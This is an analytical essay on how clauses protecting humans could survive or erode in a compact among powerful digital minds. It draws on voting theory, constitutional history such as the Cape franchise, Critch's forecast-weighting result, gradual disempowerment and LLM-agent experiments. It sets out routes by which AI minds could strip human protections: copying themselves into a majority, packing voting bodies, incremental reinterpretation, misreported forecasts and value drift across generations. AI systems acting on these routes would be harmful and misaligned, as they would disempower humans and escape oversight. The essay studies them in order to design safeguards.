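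Human drafters can do little to stop officials from accepting a repeal that lacks the required consent, but the founders of a compact among digital minds perhaps could. If software known as a treaty bot enforces the terms, its designers might build it to reject any repeal that humans haven't consented to. The protection would then depend on the procedure for updating the bot. If three quarters of all votes can replace the bot, the same majority can remove the protection.

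### Voting rules that survive their own use

The two-step trick works because the rule for changing a rule is weaker than the rule itself. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) analyses mathematically which voting rules can survive. In its model, a voting rule is a number $s$, and a proposal passes if at least $s$ of the $n$ voters support it. The voters don't yet know what proposals will come up, but each knows how likely they are to favour change and can work out from this which value of $s$ would suit them best.

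A rule $s$ is self-stable if no other rule $s'$ would attract enough votes to replace it:

$$\#\{\, i : U_i(s') > U_i(s) \,\} < s \quad \text{for every } s' \neq s$$

Here $U_i(s)$ is how well voter $i$ expects to do under rule $s$, and the left-hand side is the number of voters who would prefer the alternative.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give the example of five voters, three of whom most prefer a threshold of two votes, while one prefers three and the other prefers four. If the threshold is three, the three who prefer two have enough votes to lower it. The other two voters can then raise it back to three, so the group could go on changing its rule forever. The other thresholds aren't stable either, because four voters would lower a threshold of four to three, and all five would vote to change a threshold of one or five.

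The solution is to have one threshold, $s$, for ordinary decisions and another, $S$, for changing $s$. Every group then has a stable arrangement. Majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity, because any change would leave at least one voter worse off.

Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% and passed with 53.4%, too little to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one. Barberà and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that a simple majority can amend "inherently unstable".

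Their result assumes a fixed electorate, so it can fail if voters copy themselves. In another of their examples, four cautious voters each favour any given change with a probability of 1%, and six reformers each favour it with a probability of 99%. A threshold of eight out of ten is self-stable, since only the six reformers want to lower it. If the reformers copy themselves until there are sixteen, and the threshold stays at 80%, they have sixteen of the twenty votes. That is exactly enough to lower the threshold, and they would benefit from doing so. A rule that was stable at the signing can therefore become unstable even though no voter has changed their opinions. Unanimity doesn't have this weakness, because new voters can't overrule an existing one, however many there are. Requiring human consent has the same advantage without giving every digital mind a veto.

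### Refusing the first step

Voters who look ahead may refuse to weaken a clause, even when they would like it somewhat weaker, if they expect the weaker version to collapse. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) prove a general result about this in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their example, a ruling elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class the power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

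The same reasoning can protect humans. Suppose there are two blocs of digital minds, moderates and expansionists, and three levels of protection for humans. Moderates would like some of the humans' resources but want humans to survive, while expansionists want everything. Humans can vote under full protection but not under partial protection. At every level, a simple majority can change the terms.

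| Level of protection | Votes of humans, moderates and expansionists | Value to moderates | Value to expansionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20, 35, 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial | 0, 35, 45 | 12 | 12 |
| None | 0, 35, 45 | 4 | 15 |

The moderates and the expansionists both prefer partial protection to full protection, and together they have 80 of the 100 votes. If they looked only one step ahead, they would make the change. But the humans would then lose their votes, and the expansionists, with 45 of the remaining 80, would abolish protection altogether. Moderates who look further ahead see that they are really choosing between full protection, which is worth 10 to them, and no protection, which is worth 4, so they vote no and full protection survives.

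The theorem generalizes this by working backwards. A level is stable if no group with enough power to change it prefers some other level that is itself stable. "None" is stable because the expansionists can defend it, and "partial" is unstable because they would change it to "none". "Full" is stable because the only stable alternative is "none", and a majority of humans and moderates prefers "full".

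A clause meant to protect humans can therefore leave them worse off. Suppose humans kept their 20 votes under partial protection. They and the moderates could then block any further loss, so partial protection would be stable. The moderates could safely vote for it, and humans would lose full protection. More generous terms might not last either. If the founders added a fourth level above "full", with still more for humans, both blocs might vote to drop to "full", knowing that protection would fall no further.

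The moderates' refusal also depends on their patience. If they discount the future by 1% a year, they will accept the first step if they expect partial protection to last more than about 138 years before the expansionists abolish it. Minds that run a thousand times faster than people would experience 138 years in about seven weeks of calendar time. If the expansionists can make a binding promise to stop at partial protection, the moderates have no reason to refuse. As in the coalition model with powers of 3, 4 and 5, humans lose an accidental protection when the minds learn to trust one another. Acemoglu and his co-authors' result gives some reason to hope that a clause might survive among minds that can't make such promises, but those minds would also have found it harder to form a compact.

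### The Cape franchise

South Africa provides the clearest historical test. In the Cape Colony, men of any race who met property or income requirements had been able to vote since 1853. The other colonies that joined it in the Union of South Africa had electorates that were entirely or almost entirely white, and they refused to adopt the Cape's system. As a compromise, the South Africa Act of 1909 let the Cape keep its system. The voters whom this clause protected were not parties to the agreement, since the convention that drafted its terms had no Black or Coloured delegates ("Coloured" was the official category for people of mixed ancestry and some other groups).

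Under Section 35, Parliament could disqualify Cape voters because of their race only if both houses sat together and two thirds of their total membership agreed. Section 152 applied the same requirement to any change to Section 35 or to Section 152 itself. Parliament therefore could not legally remove the requirement by simple majority and then disqualify the voters the same way.

The white majority first reduced the value of these votes without taking any away. In 1930 Parliament extended the vote to white women only, which roughly doubled the white electorate. The change didn't need a two-thirds majority because no existing Cape voter lost the vote.

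In 1936 Parliament followed the special procedure and voted at a joint sitting, by 169 to 11, to remove Black Africans in the Cape from the common voters' roll. They could now elect only three members, who had to be white, on a separate roll. The two-thirds requirement did not protect them, because more than nine tenths of the votes were for the change and they had almost nobody in Parliament to speak for them. The appeal court rejected a challenge the following year and suggested that Parliament, which had become independent of Britain in 1931, no longer had to follow the special procedure at all.

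The National Party, which came to power in 1948, relied on that suggestion. In 1951 it passed a law moving Coloured voters to a separate roll by a simple majority in each house. In March 1952 the appeal court unanimously struck the law down. The judges accepted that Parliament was sovereign, but held that for this purpose "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority. The government responded with an Act that turned Parliament into a "High Court" with power to overrule the judges, and this body overruled them. In November the appeal court struck that Act down as well, because the supposed court was Parliament under another name.

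The government then tried to win its two-thirds majority honestly and fell short. In 1955 it enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how they were elected, which increased the government's senators from 30 to 77. The entrenched sections didn't fix the size of the Senate, so ordinary majorities were enough to make this change. With 159 members in the lower house, the two houses together grew from 207 seats to 248, and a two-thirds majority rose from 138 votes to 166. The government had therefore gained 47 supporters while the number of votes it needed rose by only 28. It also enlarged the appeal court for constitutional cases to eleven judges.

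In February 1956 the joint sitting removed the Coloured voters from the common roll by 174 votes to 68. When a voter challenged the result, the enlarged court upheld it by ten judges to one. Black Africans lost their three separate representatives in 1960, and Coloured voters lost theirs about ten years later.

Suber calls this packing the parliament. It has the same effect as copying voters, but is done by statute. The episode also shows the value of entrenchment. The two-thirds rule delayed a determined government for about five years, and the government went through elaborate legal manoeuvres when it could have ignored the judges. But nobody stopped it in that time. Anyone monitoring a compact should watch especially for proposals to change the size of the voting body or the panel of judges, even if they never mention humans. In South Africa, such a change came about eight months before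 the clause was removed.

### Scotland, Newfoundland and Germany

A party that merges into a larger agency might fare as Scotland did. When the Scottish parliament agreed to unite with England's in 1707, it insisted that the Presbyterian settlement of the Scottish church should continue "without any alteration" for ever. It then ceased to exist, and Scotland had 45 of the 558 members in the new British House of Commons. Five years after the Union, the British parliament passed the law known as the Patronage Act of 1711, which restored the right of landowners to choose parish ministers. Many Scots considered this a breach, although it was debatable whether the guarantee covered patronage. The dispute led to repeated splits in the church, and more than a third of its ministers walked out in 1843. Parliament repealed the Act in 1874. The guarantee depended on the goodwill of the majority because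 no court could enforce it and no Scottish body had to consent to changes.

Newfoundland shows what can happen when the wrong group has the power to consent to an amendment. When it joined Canada in 1949, Term 17 of the agreement protected the rights of several churches to run publicly funded schools. Under Canada's later amendment rules, the federal parliament and the provincial legislature could change the Term together, and the churches had no veto. About 55% of voters supported reform in a 1995 provincial referendum, and 73% voted to end the denominational system in another in 1997. The amendment took effect in 1998. The Catholic and Pentecostal churches objected strongly, but Catholics made up more than a third of the population, so many of them must have voted for the change or not voted. It is hard to tell whether the protected people lost their rights or gave them up. The same doubt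 would arise if a compact required the consent of "the population", except that humans might be a tiny minority of the voters.

The German Basic Law of 1949 goes further than either. Two thirds of each chamber can amend most of it, but Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect a few principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. A government can reach a two-thirds threshold by removing voters as well as by adding them. The drafters remembered that in 1933 the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies before obtaining a two-thirds majority for the law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers.

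No sentence protects Article 79(3) itself, which appears to be a gap of the kind Suber describes, though most German lawyers hold that the article protects itself by implication. The Basic Law can also be replaced lawfully, since under Article 146 it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Article 79(3) has lasted more than 75 years, the most encouraging record of these cases, but no large majority has tried to abolish what it protects, and the Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under it.

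### How long constitutions last

A protective clause also disappears if somebody replaces the whole document. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 are dead by the age of nineteen, and only about one in five reaches fifty. A constant risk of about 3.6% a year would produce similar figures, with half gone by nineteen and 16% left at fifty. These numbers suggest that human constitutions get only slightly safer as they age, which weakens the hope that a compact modelled on them would reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Minds that run a thousand times faster than people would experience nineteen years in about a week.

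Even if amendments require unanimity, members can get around the rule by replacing the whole agreement. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, allowed amendments only if every state agreed. The delegates who met in 1787 instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. In Barberà and Jackson's model, a unanimity requirement for changing the voting rule is stable, but only because the voters can't start again with a different document. A clause protecting humans would therefore have to bind any successor to the compact, and the enforcers would have to refuse to uphold a successor that left it out.

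Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also find that constitutions tend to last longer if a wide range of groups helped make them, if they are detailed, and if they are reasonably easy to amend. A very rigid compact might therefore not last as long as a more flexible one.

### How far the precedents carry over

The legal cases don't show how often protective clauses fail. The Cape franchise is famous because it failed so dramatically, while the equal vote of the states in the US Senate has survived since 1789 and attracts much less attention. Where protections have lasted, the wording may also have had little to do with it. Small American states keep their equal vote partly because their senators can defend it, and humans under a compact might have no comparable power.

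Humans would have some advantages over the people these earlier guarantees were meant to protect. South Africa's government could enlarge the Senate by an ordinary law because the drafters of 1909 had not thought to forbid it. Digital drafters could search for such gaps far more thoroughly, and their enforcers needn't retire or face a hostile government's new appointees. The Scottish guarantee failed because there was no one to uphold it, whereas a well-designed treaty bot could uphold the terms against a large majority of the minds it governed, a power no human court has had.

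Other differences would put the humans in a worse position. The National Party needed four years and much ingenuity to get from its first defeat in court to its final success. Minds a thousand times faster could do the same in a day and a half. Almost half a century passed between the South Africa Act and the end of the Cape franchise. At a thousand times the speed, that would be about 17 days. South Africa also eventually faced foreign sanctions, and in 1994 people of every race voted there. A singleton would have no outsiders to impose sanctions on it, and if it had killed the humans, their franchise could not be restored.

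Human legislators who spend ten years considering whether to abolish an entrenched clause may decide to keep it. But whole generations of digital voters could be created already committed to repeal, so the same delay might only give opponents of a protective clause time to create more voters, unless the compact had frozen the voting weights beforehand.

### The case against unamendable clauses

Making the whole clause permanent would guard against dangerous amendments, but it would also preserve any mistakes the founders made. Some founders entrench things that are plainly wrong. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress tried to prevent the Civil War by approving an amendment that would have stopped later amendments from giving it power over slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had,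 abolitionists would have had to choose between defying the Constitution and accepting slavery indefinitely.

A complete ban on amendment may also lead people who can't change a rule legally to ignore it or overthrow the system that contains it. Suber thinks rules depend on acceptance, so a sufficiently determined people would get rid of an unamendable clause anyway. But a singleton strong enough to suppress every challenge might prevent them from doing so, and a mistake in the clause could then be permanent.

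Another objection to entrenching the protective clause is that it is undemocratic for one generation to bind its successors irrevocably. Suber agrees, but adds that ignoring an entrenchment clause the people deliberately ratified is arguably just as undemocratic. The objection is harder to assess among digital minds. If ten trillion new minds want to repeal the clause, they may have a real grievance about terms they never accepted, or somebody may have created them to win the vote. The vote count would be the same in either case, so the size of a majority would be much weaker evidence of a good reason for change than it is in a human country.

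Bostrom and Shulman advise against making permanent choices early. They would instead secure enough opportunity for careful reflection and let the long-term future depend on its outcome. This is an argument against permanently fixing an exact share of the galaxy or a detailed definition of humanity, since nobody yet knows what humans will want or become. It is a weaker argument against permanent rules that keep humans alive and give them some say in that reflection, because they couldn't take part otherwise.

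If the clause protecting humans turns out to be too generous, the parties lose some resources but can reduce it later, whereas they can't correct the error if they abolish it and humans die. This difference justifies making protection much harder to remove than to extend. A mind that sees enormous value in the humans' share would reply that every year of delay permanently wastes some of it.

The parties could entrench a small core of terms and leave the rest open to revision. The core might include human survival, enough resources to live on, and a rule that changes to the protection need human consent. The size of the human share, for example, could change if humans agreed. A consent rule is better than an absolute ban on changes because humans may want to change the terms. They might want to trade a distant galaxy for something closer, or widen the clause to cover minds that its drafters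 overlooked.

The disadvantage of letting people give up their protection is that they may do it foolishly. A waiting period measured in human time would help, with a second vote ten years after the first. So would a rule that people can trade away their surplus but not what they need to stay alive. This rule would itself be a permanent choice, made early on behalf of people who haven't been born. It seems worth making, because anyone who later regretted it would still be alive.

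## How protection can be lost without an amendment

A clause that nobody can amend without human consent can still stop protecting humans. The common agency might obey every term yet give humans less each year, or its judges might start to interpret the terms differently. One version of this problem follows from a theorem about efficient agreements and could arise even if every party bargained in good faith.

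### Paying for bad predictions

Under Harsanyi's theorem, an efficient agency maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights, if the parties agree about probabilities. Critch (2017) worked out what happens when they disagree, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. But a robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can't carry it out. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always halves the cake. Outside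 that range, it gives the whole cake to the person with more weight, whatever its colour.

Critch proved that this holds generally. Call the digital minds D and the humans H, and treat each side as one party. At every step, an efficient agency chooses the action that maximizes

$$w_D\,P_D(o)\,E_D[u_D] + w_H\,P_H(o)\,E_H[u_H]$$

The starting weights are $w_D$ and $w_H$, and $o$ is everything the agency has observed so far. $P_D(o)$ is the probability that D's original beliefs gave to those observations, taking the agency's own actions as given. $E_D[u_D]$ is how well D now expects to do, by its own beliefs. The terms for H have the same meanings. The effective weights of the two sides are therefore in the ratio

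$$\frac{w_D}{w_H} \times \frac{P_D(o)}{P_H(o)}$$

so weight moves towards whichever side predicted the observations better.

Suppose the two sides start with equal weights and disagree about ten independent events. The digital minds give each event a probability of 0.8, humans give each 0.5, and all ten happen. The ratio of the digital minds' weight to the humans' becomes (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, or about 110 to 1, so humans keep about 0.9% of the weight, even though nobody has broken or changed the terms of the agreement. If both sides have logarithmic utilities, humans also get about 0.9% of the resources. If both have linear utilities, humans get nothing.

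With forecasts of 0.8, it would be lucky for all ten events to happen. If only eight happened, the ratio would be about 7 to 1 and humans would keep about 13%. But if eighty out of a hundred such events happened, the ratio would be about 235 million to 1. Small advantages in forecasting also add up over many events. If the digital minds assign a probability of 0.55 to events that humans rate at 0.5, and 550 out of 1,000 happen, the ratio is about 150 to 1.

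Humans might gladly sign such a deal because they would expect to gain from it. If their forecasts for the ten events were right, about five would happen, and humans' weight would rise to roughly 90%.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, point out that the result covers any number of parties and has implications for treaties. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops it further and studies how a simple agent of this kind behaves in a simple environment. Critch and Russell (2017) add that building bets into a contract helps negotiations only if the parties will still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. A powerful digital party that had lost its bets might revolt. Humans who had lost theirs would have the same grievance but probably couldn't act on it.

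The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and have finished learning from them. Sensible humans who knew that digital minds were better forecasters would adopt the minds' forecasts, and the weights would then stay fixed, because they shift only when the parties' beliefs differ. But humans would have to know that the stated forecasts were honest, and Critch lists the temptation to misreport beliefs among the problems he leaves open. He also expects that a party might trade some of its weight for information, so humans could give up part of their weight to get the forecasts they needed to protect it.

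Digital minds might also make their own predictions come true. A mind that runs a factory can predict the factory's output and then produce exactly that much. Critch and Russell acknowledge that parties usually keep living in the world where their agent acts, but leave this for separate study.

### Terms that would stop the shift

The simplest safeguard is to fix the weights in the founding terms and forbid the agency to adjust them. In the cake example, this lowers each side's expected satisfaction from 27 to 20. But much of that loss is illusory, because Alice and Bob can't both have a 90% chance of winning. If their satisfactions can be compared, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake produces 40.

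The parties could instead set a floor and bet only what is above it. Suppose, extending Critch's figures, that a quarter of a cake is worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25. If the robot guarantees each person a quarter and lets them bet the remaining half, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. The floor halves the expected gain from betting and removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

Guaranteeing humans a small minimum share would take very little from the digital parties. If humans start with 0.01% of everything, keeping that share out of the bets only stops the others from winning that 0.01%. This seems the best option for humans, because losing their share would be disastrous and they may not be able to tell whether a bet is fair.

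The agency could also keep the weights fixed by using a single forecast for all parties, perhaps from a neutral arbiter. Each party would have to accept decisions based on forecasts it thinks are wrong, and humans would have to trust the arbiter. If a digital trustee bargained for humans, its predictions would count instead of theirs. The shift in weights would do humans little harm as long as the trustee predicted as accurately as its rivals and stayed loyal.

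### New readings of old words

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that people now write, interpret and enforce the law, so human judgement affects how even rigid wording is applied. The paper predicts that AI will take over more of this work, until the politicians who nominally make the law ask AI systems what the law is. Under a compact, digital minds would probably do most of this work from the start.

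Suppose the protective clause says that humans own the Earth. A judge rules that ownership allows a temporary cable across an uninhabited desert. A later judge cites this ruling to allow a permanent cable, and another allows mining ten kilometres down, where nobody lives. Each decision is close to the one before. If every ruling removes 1% of the protection that remains, 500 rulings leave humans with less than 1% of what they started with. A court that ran a thousand times faster than people, and issued one such ruling in each week of its own time, would issue all 500 in three and a half days.

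Judges could limit this kind of erosion by comparing each proposal with the original guarantee instead of the latest precedent. If the clause also forbade any total loss above 5%, the sixth ruling in this series would breach it. But this works only for things the drafters could measure, so it would do little to preserve the meaning of "consent" or "a say".

Laws can also become useless to humans if humans can no longer understand them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems might write rules for other machines to process, leaving people unable to deal with the legal system without AI help. A human who wanted to complain about a breach would then need a digital mind to explain what the clause had come to mean.

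### Successors who care less

The minds that interpret and enforce the compact may also change. An agency can store the founders' values exactly, but the parties will want more capable successors, and those won't be exact copies. Each generation would design or train the next, and some concern for humans could be lost each time.

Competition could erode protection for humans even if the designers copied values perfectly. Suppose computing power is fixed and each generation of minds lasts one subjective year. Lineages that honour the protection clause spend 1% of their resources on humans and therefore leave 1% fewer successors. If they start as 99% of the population, they fall to 1% after about 914 generations, or eleven calendar months if the minds run a thousand times faster than humans. If protection takes only 0.01% of their resources, the same decline takes about 92 calendar years.

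Copying errors could erode protection much faster. If 1% of each generation's successors fail to inherit any concern for humans, and nothing reverses the loss, the share of the population with that concern would fall from 99% to below half after 68 generations, or about 25 days. These figures are invented, but they suggest that careless design threatens a cheap clause more than competition does. The agency could largely remove the competitive pressure by taxing every lineage equally to pay for the clause, but the tax would not correct copying errors.

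Bostrom and Shulman warn that norms may be fragile when AI speeds up cultural change and propaganda. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such change could also become more dangerous to humans. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but ideas that spread among AIs would not need humans to survive.

AI traits can spread to later models without anyone deciding that they should, as happened on a small scale with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In early 2023, the chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, and later models trained on them. Even Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, and companies now usually train models not to do this.

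### Promises that nobody enforces

A legal protection can stop working, even if its wording never changes, when it isn't enforced. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. In 1898 Louisiana adopted literacy and property tests for voters, but exempted men who could vote before 1867 and their sons and grandsons, almost all of whom were white. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. When a Black voter from Alabama challenged similar rules in 1903, the Supreme Court refused to help him, partly because it doubted that it could enforce an order against the people of a state. Effective federal enforcement began only in 1965.

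A treaty bot with enough force wouldn't share the Court's difficulty, and its enforcement needn't weaken over time. But it would act only on breaches it recognized, and evasions like Louisiana's are designed to look like something else. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A clause reserving a valuable asteroid for humans would therefore need closer watching than a clause reserving a distant, less useful one.

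### Staying rich and becoming irrelevant

Growth can make a guarantee negligible even if the agency always delivers the full amount. Suppose humans receive a fixed amount of energy that equals 1% of the total when the parties sign, and the total doubles every year. After ten years humans have about 0.001% of it, and after twenty about one part in 100 million. They can still power their homes, but they can no longer buy much influence or pay for enough digital guardians to watch the rest of the economy.

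In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain rich but lose influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or suppliers stop making what humans need.

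The clause would prevent the dilution if it gave humans a percentage of everything, including new assets such as those the minds acquired in space, but not if it covered only what existed at the signing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because most of the new wealth came from things the aristocrats didn't own.

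### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we underestimate it because we have never seen a society without it.

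In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People can buy things mainly because they have done work that somebody wanted. States likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so can give less weight to what their citizens want.

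If AI does the work, this dependence disappears, and the deliberate controls weaken too. Workers can't strike effectively if nobody needs their labor, and people without wages have less to spend or donate. Attempts to repair one system may put more strain on another. A state that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

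This argument is especially strong for a compact among digital minds, which might not need human labour even at the start. The clause alone would then have to provide the protection that dependence on human labour provides today. Drafters could create an artificial dependence by requiring a human signature before the agency spent money, but the agency would have a reason to treat the signature as a formality or find ways to act without one.

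The evidence from rentier states is suggestive at best. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers. States also pay pensions to people who will never work again, but pensioners can vote, and so can their younger relatives. No historical case combines a strong legal guarantee with a government that does not depend at all on the people it protects.

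### Replies to the argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse them, such as protest, political mobilization and changes in what people think AI is for. He calls this technological determinism, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can still choose not to walk through.

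Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is about to. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden political upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could lead to futures that a steady extrapolation would not predict.

Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They answer that companies would use their growing economic power to influence the state and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Jedlička is right that this doesn't make the outcome inevitable, but his reply is much stronger for the period before a compact than for life under one. A strike or an uprising works because somebody needs the strikers or fears the crowd, and a singleton might not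 need or fear people at all. In that case, effective opposition would have to come from digital minds that took the humans' side.

Obedient AIs might not protect people either, even if their owners told them to defend human influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could push society somewhere nobody wanted even if every AI followed its instructions, because firms and states that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. A singleton could restrain this competition, so a compact would remove one of the main causes of the drift they describe. Whether it would also protect humans would depend on what the minds in charge wanted.

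### Asking an earlier mind

One way to preserve that concern is to let earlier minds judge later ones. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a veto over edits to a single mind, and this could be extended to cover replacing a mind with a successor. Each party to a compact could store a copy of itself when it signs. Before replacing its judges or negotiators with a new model, it would wake the stored copy, show it how the new model behaved, and ask for its consent.

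Which saved version gets the veto matters a great deal. If each generation needs approval only from the one just before it, small changes can accumulate, as they did with the court's rulings. The version from the signing can catch the accumulated change, but after thousands of subjective years it may not understand what it is reviewing. Requiring approval from both versions would guard against both problems, but it would also lead to many more refusals.

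A designer might also keep submitting variations of a harmful change until one is approved. Suppose the saved mind wrongly approves a harmful change 5% of the time. If the designer submits fifty variations, each to a freshly restored copy, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 92%. The copies won't remember the earlier refusals, so the procedure needs a permanent record of them and a limit on new attempts.

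The saved minds might never have cared about humans, and their vetoes would then preserve that indifference. Humans could instead nominate a mind, such as an emulation of somebody they trusted. But even a loyal mind could veto only the changes submitted to it, and growth and lost bets can weaken the humans' position without any change to a mind.

### Judges from the founding generation

Copies of judges from the time of the signing would deal more directly with reinterpretation. Bostrom and Shulman expect that exact copies of minds committed to minority rights could make those rights very stable. Such a copy would know what "the Earth" meant to the people and minds who signed, and could reject a reading that had developed gradually over 500 cases.

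But such a judge would enforce the bargain even where it was bad for humans. If the founding terms let the agency shift weight towards better forecasters, the judge would uphold the shift. If they promised humans a fixed amount of energy, the judge would rule that humans who got that amount had received all they were owed. The parties would also have to choose judges who cared about the clause and not only about their own shares.

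### A contented majority

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a supermajority of contented digital minds. This is the most promising answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because the agency would still depend on its digital population. If most of that population cared about humans, neglecting humans would anger the minds the agency relied on.

The objection is that somebody would have engineered this support. Shulman and Bostrom note that parents and schools teach children to respect existing institutions, and most of us accept that. Genetically engineering embryos to have specific loyalties would be far more controversial, even if it were safe and available to everyone, because it would bypass the child's mind and will.

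They reply, as they do about human privileges, that programmers have to choose some preferences and can add respect for humans with minimal intervention. Parents, by contrast, can leave the natural default of human reproduction alone. An engineered human might also have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted one, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt about disappointing her parents.

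This reply gives some reason to think the design doesn't wrong the minds, but their approval still isn't good evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom and Shulman accept this in their later work, where they advise against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. The proposal's "high-welfare" condition is therefore essential, and somebody would have to check the minds' welfare without relying on what they had been built to say.

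A mild preference for keeping the arrangement leaves the minds freer to change their views, but argument or competition can erode it more easily. A preference strong enough to survive thousands of generations would be closer to indoctrination. A reasonable compromise would be to put most of the protection into floors and consent rules, so that the majority would need only enough goodwill to leave these in place.

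### Signs of erosion

Kulveit and colleagues propose a range of measurements but warn that there is often no outside standard to compare them with. The parties to a compact could create a standard by recording each figure at the signing. An observer could then track:

- The human share of energy, matter and new assets. A falling percentage indicates dilution even if human living standards are rising.
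- The weight that the agency gives to human preferences. The agency could publish its forecasts and every adjustment, and auditors could see how it decides test cases where humans and digital minds want different things.
- How often founding judges disagree with current ones. The founding judges should decide a sample of recent cases without seeing the precedents in between.
- Support for the clause in each new generation of minds, together with how often saved earlier versions veto a proposed successor.
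- How often human votes, vetoes or complaints change what the agency does, and how long it takes to put a confirmed breach right.
- The length and complexity of the laws, and whether people can explain a ruling that affects them without AI help.
- The proportion of major decisions and spending that AI systems control without human supervision.
- The fraction of their income that humans spend on food, land and energy.

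The number of complaints is a poor measure by itself, because it could fall if the agency behaved better or if people had given up. Guardians could test whether the clause still works by arranging small breaches with the enforcers' overseers and filing complaints about them. If the court upheld nineteen of the first twenty test complaints but only twelve of the latest twenty, the clause would be getting weaker.

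## What experiments with present AI systems show

Researchers can already put groups of AI agents under common rules and watch what happens to the rules. The agents are language models, and a program repeatedly gives them a description of their situation and prompts them for their next action. They are much weaker than the minds that might form a compact, but they can propose laws, vote, burn down one another's simulated houses and lie about their finances.

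### Submitting to a sovereign

The 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would be constantly at war, and would escape by handing their power to a single sovereign. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *Artificial Leviathan* with nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent started with two units of food and ten of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate and brought its own subordinates with it.

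In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under one sovereign. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before the agents united to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events and united after about three weeks, but they took more than 90 days on average when they could remember only the previous day.

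The prompts explain much of this result. They told the agents that they were self-centred and unrestrained by ethics, and that they should concede only to someone who had beaten them many times. Some of the fall in violence also follows directly from the rules, because an agent that had conceded couldn't attack its superior or resist when the superior took its food, and the sovereign gained no status by robbing subordinates. A useful control would have let subordinates leave, to show whether they preferred the peace or just had no way out of it.

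This route to a singleton is also closer to conquest than to an agreement. The agents submitted one at a time after losing fights, and nobody negotiated limits on the sovereign, which could take as much of their land and food as it wanted.

### Voting on a tax

For *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera gave AI agents in the video game Minecraft a constitution that they could amend. The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o. The constitution required 25 voters to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest as a tax, at regular intervals during a 20-minute game. Three other agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes. Partway through, the agents commented on the constitution, an "election manager" agent turned their comments into amendments, and the voters decided which to adopt. The new constitution took effect after ten minutes.

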